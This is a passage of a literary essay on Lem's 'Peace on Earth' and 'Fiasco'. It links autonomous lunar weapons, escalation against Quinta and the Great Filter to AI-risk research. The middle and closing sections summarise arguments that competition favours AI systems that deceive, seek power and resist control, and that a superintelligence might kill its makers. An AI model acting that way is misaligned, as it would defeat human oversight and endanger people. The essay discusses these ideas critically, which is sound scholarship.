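The ban on looking applied only to people. The machines in each zone had to spy on the neighbouring zones and keep the neighbours' spies out, so they received more and more autonomy to do both jobs well. Fighting broke out between zones, and eventually all communication with the Moon stopped.

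Robin Murphy's Robohub review lists what people on Earth imagine after a couple of decades without news. The robots may be gone, or they may have become peaceful. They may have grown into a supreme intelligence that wants the Earth, or the winning robots may have run out of targets on the Moon and be looking for new ones. Lem's governments, now more afraid of the Moon, don't go to war with one another over this. After several expeditions fail, the Lunar Agency turns to Tichy.

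Tichy explores the surface through remote-controlled bodies that copy his movements, at first humanoid ones and later one that can take the shape of different animals. Culture.pl compares the device to bomb-disposal robots already in use. Murphy, who works on rescue robots, thinks Lem underrated the difficulty of controlling such bodies. Her favourite of Tichy's shapes is a dachshund, and she asks how a man would know how to move like a dog or make sense of the view from so close to the ground. Operators tire quickly even with humanoid robots. She concludes that Tichy would need an intelligent assistance program to turn his intentions into the right movements.

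If she is right, Tichy's inspection is less direct than it looks, because he would be relying on one machine to learn about the others. Such a program would also have to turn the dachshund's sensor readings into something a man could understand, and he would have no way to check its work.

Just before Tichy returns to Earth, a laser cuts the connection between the two halves of his brain. Surgeons had performed a similar operation on patients with severe epilepsy, and from the 1960s the neuroscientist Roger Sperry and his colleagues tested some of them. When the experimenters showed an object only to the right hemisphere, a patient could pick it out by touch with the left hand but could not name it, because speech usually depends on the left hemisphere. Tichy likewise can't recall much of what happened on the Moon, but his right hemisphere may remember it. Rival intelligence services therefore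 pursue him for a memory that he can't put into words. Much of the comedy comes from his left arm and leg, which act on their own, often against his wishes. With the help of his friend Professor Tarantoga, he finally learns to communicate with that hemisphere.

By then the memory hardly matters, because Tichy has unknowingly brought back lunar dust that quietly ruins the Earth's computers and the records stored in them. The dust is a product of necroevolution, which Lem had already described in *The Invincible*. Culture.pl notes that Lem had written about the destruction of information before. The swarm in *The Invincible* erases people's memories, and in *Memoirs Found in a Bathtub* a bacterium eats the world's paper.

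The mission to find out what the weapons were doing thus lets them out. The ban on looking had made the Moon impossible to supervise, but it had also kept the weapons confined there.

### Ignorance, helplessness and hostility

People who worry about machines getting out of control may mean that nobody knows what the machines are doing, that nobody can stop them, or that the machines have turned on their makers. Each of these can happen without the others. A soldier can switch off a drone even if no one understands how its software recognises a tank. The crew of a missile silo know where their missile is going after launch, but they can't call it back. A hostile machine could be harmless if guards who understood it kept it locked up.

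In *Peace on Earth*, the treaty requires people to be ignorant of the weapons from the first day, and they know nothing at all once the messages stop. They later lose the ability to stop the machines, but don't notice because nobody is in a position to try. They discover this through the failed expeditions on the Moon and the dust on Earth.

The characters fear hostility to humanity more than they encounter it. They expect an invasion, but no armed invasion comes. Machines attack Tichy because he intrudes in zones they have orders to defend. The dust developed among machines, in a place without people, so nothing in its history gave it a reason to hate humans, and it does damage without malice, much as rust does.

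The governments' mistake was partly that they prepared for the wrong danger. Soldiers and interceptors might have been some use against an invasion, but the danger arrived as dust on an astronaut, and Earth needed a long quarantine for anything that came back.

### Selection without a breeder

Forty years after Lem's essay, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made a related argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection needs only variation, a way for successful traits to pass to the next generation, and differences in how well the variants spread. Hendrycks argues that AI will meet all three conditions. Developers make many systems and copy the ones that do well, and companies and armies that stop to supervise their systems lose ground to those that don't. He expects that over time this will favour deception, the pursuit of power and resistance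 to control, even if nobody intends it.

The lunar factories meet the same conditions, since programs supply the variation and simulated battles determine what carries over. But selection there rewards different traits. Hendrycks's systems operate among people, who choose which ones to use, so deceiving people can help a system get chosen. Lem's machines have no people to deceive on the Moon and compete only with other machines, so selection leaves them indifferent to humans.

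The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024). They argue that selection by people with foresight is more like domestication than like evolution in the wild. Breeders made dogs tamer than wolves because they wanted tame animals, and buyers of AI will also want obedient, safe systems, so even fierce competition between companies need not produce selfish machines. They do agree with Hendrycks that AI systems which went feral and reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous.

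That exception describes Lem's Moon almost exactly, because the governments set up a breeding programme and then barred the breeders from it. For AI that people do choose, the dispute is about whether buyers can see the traits they care about and can insist on them without giving up too much else. No commander wants a drone that attacks friendly troops, so competition between armies should weed such drones out. But a commander who stops requiring a person to approve each shot gains speed at once, and may not see the danger until something goes badly wrong. Competition could therefore produce weapons that avoid attacking their own side but that nobody really supervises.

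A later paper, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, does not assume that machines are selfish. It argues that governments and economies serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. If machines supplied both, people could gradually lose their influence without any system rebelling. The redundant generals in Lem's essay lose their posts in much the same way.

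### Two minds or two blocs

The book partly supports Lem's statement that his subject was two minds in one brain, not politics. It opens with Tichy's injury, returns to it throughout, and draws on a good deal of real neurology. Lem estimated that this part of the plot was 80% science and 20% invention.

Lem nevertheless gave the book the same title as *Pacem in terris*, the encyclical that Pope John XXIII issued in 1963, six months after the Cuban missile crisis. The pope called for disarmament with "an effective system of mutual control", which the lunar treaty rules out. Lem also included pages from his essay on the arms race in the second chapter. He built the book around a political argument, which readers can assess without knowing his motives.

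The two subjects also have more in common than his statement suggests. Tichy's right hemisphere has knowledge that it can't report, and it moves half his body on its own. Earth likewise can't find out what the weapons on the Moon are doing, or control them. The Polish critic Jerzy Jarzębski made the connection by giving his afterword to the novel the title "Planetary Callotomy", after the operation that divides the brain.

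Murphy's Robohub review offers a more political reading, in which robots could be a threat but politicians are a bigger one. Most of the plot supports this. Politicians sent the weapons to the Moon and forbade anyone to watch them, the people hunting Tichy are government agents, and the machines mostly do what their makers set them up to do. The dust fits her reading less well. No politician ordered it or knew it existed, and even a wise government would be helpless against it once it had reached the Earth.

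## Fiasco: forced contact, escalation and the Great Filter

The humans in *Fiasco* destroy Quinta even though people stay in command throughout. Captain Steergard of the *Hermes* gives the orders, the others in his crew of ten can argue with him, and the ship's weapons mostly do what he intends.

The novel opens with a smaller disaster, more than a century earlier. On Saturn's moon Titan, a young pilot called Parvis takes a giant walking machine into dangerous country to look for missing men, including his teacher, Pirx. He knows too little about the ground or the machine, and when he gets trapped he freezes himself in the hope of being rescued later. Doctors on the starship eventually revive one of the frozen men, who cannot remember who he was and takes the name Mark Tempe. Heller thinks this episode foreshadows the later catastrophe, since affection and pride lead a decent man to act without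 knowing enough.

The expedition is also in a hurry. In the novel, two civilizations can communicate only during a short "window of contact", which Revista El Diletante describes as a passage between two lines of evolution that may vanish. Distance makes this worse. Astronomers who discover a civilization 500 light years away see it as it was 500 years ago. Even a ship travelling at almost the speed of light would need another 500 years to get there, and by then a thousand-year window would have closed. Lem's starship avoids this delay by using a black hole, but the crew can't leave Quinta alone for a few centuries and try again, so going home looks like giving up for good.

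### Noise from Quinta

Father Arago, a Dominican monk, travels with the crew as a physician and moral adviser. Early on, he gets Steergard to state that the mission's purpose is to seek contact peacefully, and that the ship will have to go home if the Quintans don't want it.

As the *Hermes* approaches, every radio source on Quinta starts jamming, and nobody answers the ship's signals. The crew sees traces of activity on the planet's moon, but no Quintans and no space travel. They capture two dead satellites, both infected with virus-like molecules that probably destroyed them, according to Kirkus Reviews. The crew concludes that rival powers on Quinta are fighting a long cold war, much like the one on twentieth-century Earth.

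A cold war would explain all of this, since rivals might well jam each other's radios and sabotage each other's satellites. But dead satellites and a deserted moon would look the same if the war had ended long ago. The timing of the jamming is also odd, because powers that had been enemies for years wouldn't need visitors to make them start. Each may have wanted to stop the others from allying with the visitors, or the whole planet may have agreed not to talk. Heller points out that the crew never considers that the Quintans may simply want to be left alone, even though Arago had made Steergard plan for that case.

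The men next send down an unmanned probe, the *Gabriel*, and four missiles come up after it. The probe's computer has instructions to keep its engine from being captured, because the crew thinks the engine gives them a technical advantage. When capture seems close, the computer improvises a way to blow up the probe, which destroys the missiles too. The Quintans have now seen a foreign machine destroy four of theirs. The crew takes the missiles for an attack, though they may have been sent to investigate, as the *Gabriel* was.

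Then a large mass suddenly forms near the *Hermes*. The automatic defences put up a shield and jerk the ship away, and the violent jolt helps convince the crew that they are under attack. The Kirkus reviewer reports an attack "with devastating weapons" as fact, so even a reader can adopt the crew's interpretation without noticing. In both incidents, a machine acted first, under rules that people had given it, and the people had to work out afterwards what had happened.

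### Making a planet answer

Steergard now turns to compellence, which means using threats or force to make another party act rather than to deter it from acting. The American economist Thomas Schelling coined the word in *Arms and Influence* (1966) and explained why compellence is usually harder than deterrence. A state that wants to deter an enemy can wait, but to compel one it has to move first and set a deadline. The enemy also has to understand what to do and believe that the punishment will stop once it complies.

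The crew decides to make Quinta's moon collapse inward, as a show of strength that no government could hide from its people. A clean collapse needs even pressure on all sides, but Quintan missiles destroy some of the crew's rockets, and large fragments of the moon fall on the planet and devastate it. The men blame the Quintans for interfering, though most states would shoot at foreign rockets closing in on their moon, and the crew had already seen missiles chase a single probe. The Quintans could also learn little from an exploding moon about what the strangers wanted them to do.

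Arago and Tempe suggest projecting cartoons onto the planet's clouds. This time the Quintans respond by inviting the humans to land. The cartoons may have persuaded them, or they may have been afraid, since they had just lost their moon and the device that drew the pictures could also serve as a powerful beam weapon.

The crew doesn't trust the invitation and sends down an empty copy of the *Hermes*. The Quintans apparently disable it before it lands, and the men take this as proof of treachery. But if the Quintans realized the ship was a fake, they had reason to suspect a bomb. The crew retaliates by shattering the ring of ice the Quintans had built around their planet, and the falling ice causes massive destruction.

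By this point the crew's actions no longer fit its own theory. If Quinta is divided between hostile powers, the one that invited the ship may not be the one that shot at the decoy, and breaking the ring punishes both. Any power that talks to the visitors might also gain a terrifying ally, so its rivals have good reason to prevent the conversation. In that case, no single government can give the crew what it demands. If the theory is wrong and the Quintans are united, the crew is attacking people who have made fairly clear that they want no visitors.

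Each threat also leaves Steergard with fewer choices. After losing the *Gabriel*, he could have gone home one probe short. After he breaks the moon, going home would mean he had killed a great many Quintans for nothing. Once the ring is broken too, he has little left to threaten except the planet itself, and he gives the Quintans an ultimatum to communicate or die. He admits that he wouldn't carry it out, because he feels guilty about the destruction already caused.

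The crew makes these choices "in discussion with their supercomputer DEUS", as Classic SF with Andy Johnson puts it. According to Kirkus, DEUS's reactions helped to save the ship when the mass appeared. But working out the best way to get an answer doesn't settle whether anyone is entitled to one. Arago addresses that question. He holds, with little change from the start of the mission, that contact has to be voluntary on both sides and that no other kind will succeed.

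### The missed signal

The Quintans give in to the ultimatum and agree to receive Tempe. Steergard sends him down with orders to answer a regular call signal. If he fails to answer, the *Hermes* will attack.

This last threat is closer to deterrence, since it is meant to stop the Quintans from harming the envoy. Deterrence works only if the other side can avoid the punishment by behaving well, and the Quintans can't make Tempe answer his radio. A missed call is also poor evidence that they have hurt him. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that they hurt him and, if they don't, a one in ten chance that he misses a call for some harmless reason. A missed call then means they have hurt him only about 53% of the time.

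Tempe finds nobody at the landing site. He wanders off and becomes absorbed in living things that look like a cross between trees and fungus. When he remembers the signal, he is too far from his radio to answer it. The *Hermes* attacks, and Tempe realizes what the Quintans are just before he dies. Steergard had said that he would not destroy Quinta, but his own rule left no time to find out why Tempe was late.

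### A mirror or a closed door

The literary scholar Peter Swirski reads the Quintans as an allegory of humanity. In the chapter "Fiasco" of his book *Stanislaw Lem: Philosopher of the Future* (2015), he points to a scene in which Tempe looks into a mirror and murmurs, "You'll see the Quintans". He sees the novel as a warning that a small disturbance in the balance of power could also end in total destruction on Earth. The crew is drawn into the local cold war and comes to behave like military dictators.

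Others think that the Quintans are beyond human understanding. Lem.pl's description of the novel stresses that they avoid contact at all costs and that their strangeness remains "inscrutable". *A philosophy of first contact* groups *Fiasco* with *Solaris* and *His Master's Voice* as books in which people meet something alien and fail to understand it. It says Lem's target in them is the "myth of cognitive universality", the assumption that intelligent beings must be able to understand one another.

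The plot partly supports both readings. The Quintans jam radios, shoot at intruders and yield to an ultimatum, all of which people do too. But the crew never learns why, and Tempe doesn't recognize the Quintans when they are in front of him. Threats may need less shared understanding than conversation does. A creature only has to want to survive to respond to a falling moon, so the Quintans' surrender is weak evidence that they think like humans. Swirski himself writes of their "indelibly alien character", and his reading works best as an account of the crew, who see their own history in Quinta.

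### The Great Filter

If Quinta is what the crew believes it to be, it suggests an answer to the old question of why astronomers have found no sign of anyone else. In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) gave this question its best-known form. He started from the fact that nothing among the billion trillion stars in view looks as if a civilization has spread across it. He reasoned that something must stop nearly all dead matter from producing such a civilization, and he called it the Great Filter. It may lie in the past, for instance in the origin of life or of complex cells, but humanity should be worried if it lies in the future.

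In the version closest to Lem's, the filter is an arms race. Every technical civilization invents weapons that can destroy it, splits into rivals who build them out of fear, and eventually uses them. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's two conditions for a technology to be the filter. Virtually all advanced civilizations must discover it, and the discovery must lead "almost universally" to disaster.

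"Almost universally" is a very strict requirement. Suppose 1,000 civilizations reach the dangerous stage and each has the same independent chance *p* of getting through it and spreading. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^1,000. For that to be at least one half,

*p* ≤ 1 − 0.5^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.07%.

Even if arms races killed 99% of civilizations, they would not explain the silence, because the chance of seeing no civilizations would still be only about one in 23,000.

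Hanson makes the same complaint about social explanations in general. He thinks it possible, though unlikely, that only one world in a million at humanity's stage avoids nuclear war or ecological disaster. Even that would explain only six of the twenty-one factors of ten needed to filter a billion trillion stars down to one. He prefers to put most of the difficulty in biology. His illustration includes nine hard biological steps, the need for a suitable star, and the risk that a civilization destroys itself or permanently bans colonization. In *The Great Filter*, Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) give each of these eleven factors, only one of which involves self-destruction, a one-in-a-hundred chance of success. Multiplied together, they give 10⁻²², or roughly one success among all the stars in the observable universe.

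A defender of the arms-race version can reply that the risk recurs every year. The 2017 biotechnology paper includes a case equivalent to a 0.1% annual chance of catastrophe. Half of all civilizations would then be gone after about 700 years, and only one in 10²⁴ would last 56,000 years. Survival would fall to the 0.07% in the example above after about 7,300 years. But about 60% of civilizations would still be alive after 500 years, and some of those could have sent out ships. The arms race therefore works as a filter only if it keeps civilizations at home while the risk accumulates.

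The objection also applies to civilizations that survive but choose not to expand. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, calculates that a probe at 1% of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in about ten million years, less than 0.1% of the galaxy's age. A single old civilization that chose to send such probes could seed a large region, even if the others did not.

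### Where Quinta fits

On Quinta, an arms race may have stopped a civilization from expanding without destroying it. The Quintans are alive and have the technology for space travel, but the crew theorizes that their rivalry has made space a battlefield and stopped their industry from developing. A permanent stalemate would keep them at home as surely as extinction, so it would count as part of the filter in Hanson's scheme. Jamming would also explain why nobody hears from them.

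It doesn't explain why nobody would notice them. Jamming fills a planet's surroundings with radio noise, which makes the planet easier to detect. Astronomers in the novel picked out Quinta from a great distance. If the galaxy were full of planets like it, radio telescopes should find strange emissions with no message in them, and so far they haven't. By Hanson's reasoning, finding a real Quinta would be bad news, because it would mean that life often gets about as far as humanity and then stops. He put this in the title of a later post, *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news* (2021).

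Earth is a bigger difficulty, because the people of *Fiasco* have outgrown their cold war, united their planet and reached another star, so at least one civilization in the novel has got through the filter. Hanson quotes the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, who argued that a species must lose its aggression to survive its nuclear weapons, and would then be the least likely to pursue "galactic imperialism". He replied that nobody has shown that peaceful species are more likely to stay at home. Lem's astronauts come from the kind of peaceful society Sagan and Newman described, and they wreck the first inhabited planet they reach.

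Visitors destroy Quinta, rather than its own arms race. This is closer to what Wilman and colleagues call the "deadly probes" hypothesis, in which machines from one civilization destroy the others. A weakness of this hypothesis is that somebody has to send the probes. Hanson asks why such destroyers would not also settle the systems they visit. If they did, astronomers should be able to see them.

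### Who thought of it first

The idea that the universe seems silent because civilizations destroy themselves is older than *Fiasco*. In 1961 the German astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner estimated in *Science* how long technical civilizations last. He gave a 60% chance that a civilization destroys all its higher life, typically within decades, and a 5% chance that it destroys life altogether. He expected the rest to degenerate or lose interest in technology after tens of thousands of years. The average lifetime came to about 6,500 years, so few civilizations would exist at the same time and the nearest would be far away.

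Lem discussed von Hoerner's hypothesis in *Summa Technologiae* (1964), along with the work of the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovsky. He was interested in why astronomers saw no "miracles", meaning engineering on the scale of stars. He also proposed that, even without war, scientific knowledge might grow faster than a civilization could process it, and the civilization might then close itself off from the outside world. *Fiasco* came out twelve years before Hanson's essay, but the arms-race explanation was already a quarter of a century old. Lem added a stalemate that traps a civilization without destroying it, and a visitor who insists on contact.

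### AI as the filter

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the radio astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) proposed AI as a new candidate for the Great Filter. AI improves much faster than space travel, so a civilization will probably build a superintelligence before it has a second planet to fall back on. Garrett warns that rival groups may put AI into their weapons, and that decisions made at machine speed may escalate a conflict into nuclear war. A superintelligence may also kill its makers, perhaps with an engineered virus. He doubts that regulation can keep up.

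He puts the lifetime of a technical civilization, *L*, at 100 to 200 years. The Drake equation estimates how many civilizations are broadcasting by multiplying the rate at which they appear by how long they last. With optimistic values for the other terms, it reduces to *N* ≈ 0.01 × *L*, which gives one or two civilizations in the galaxy. That would explain why radio searches have found nothing.

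It does much less to explain why no civilization has spread. Garrett's figures imply one new civilization every hundred years, or about 100 million over ten billion years. For an even chance that none escaped collapse, each one's chance of escaping would have to be no higher than about one in 144 million. He writes that "almost all" would collapse, which is far too weak a claim to explain why none has spread.

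Garrett's critics have mostly focused on the machines. Wilman and colleagues accept the danger to humanity but call the implications for the Great Filter "less clear-cut", since a superintelligence that had killed its makers would be well suited to long journeys between stars. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) adds that probes that copy themselves need AI to function, and that once a civilization has launched them, its later death no longer matters to the puzzle. This criticism is weaker against Garrett's war scenario than against his rebellious superintelligence, because a nuclear war could destroy the machines along with the people.

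Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, suggests that surviving machines might stay put because they never become conscious and stop working once their makers have died out. Lem had already imagined machines that keep working after their makers are gone in *The Invincible*, though they never leave Regis III. Ivliev discusses Sergey Popov's proposal that a rational AI would see no point in a galactic empire, and replies that it might still want backups. Sending a few probes is rational if they cost less than the value of surviving multiplied by the yearly or longer-term risk of losing everything, and for an advanced civilization the cost would be tiny. Ivliev agrees that AI may destroy civilizations before they reach that stage, but then it would have to do so almost every time.
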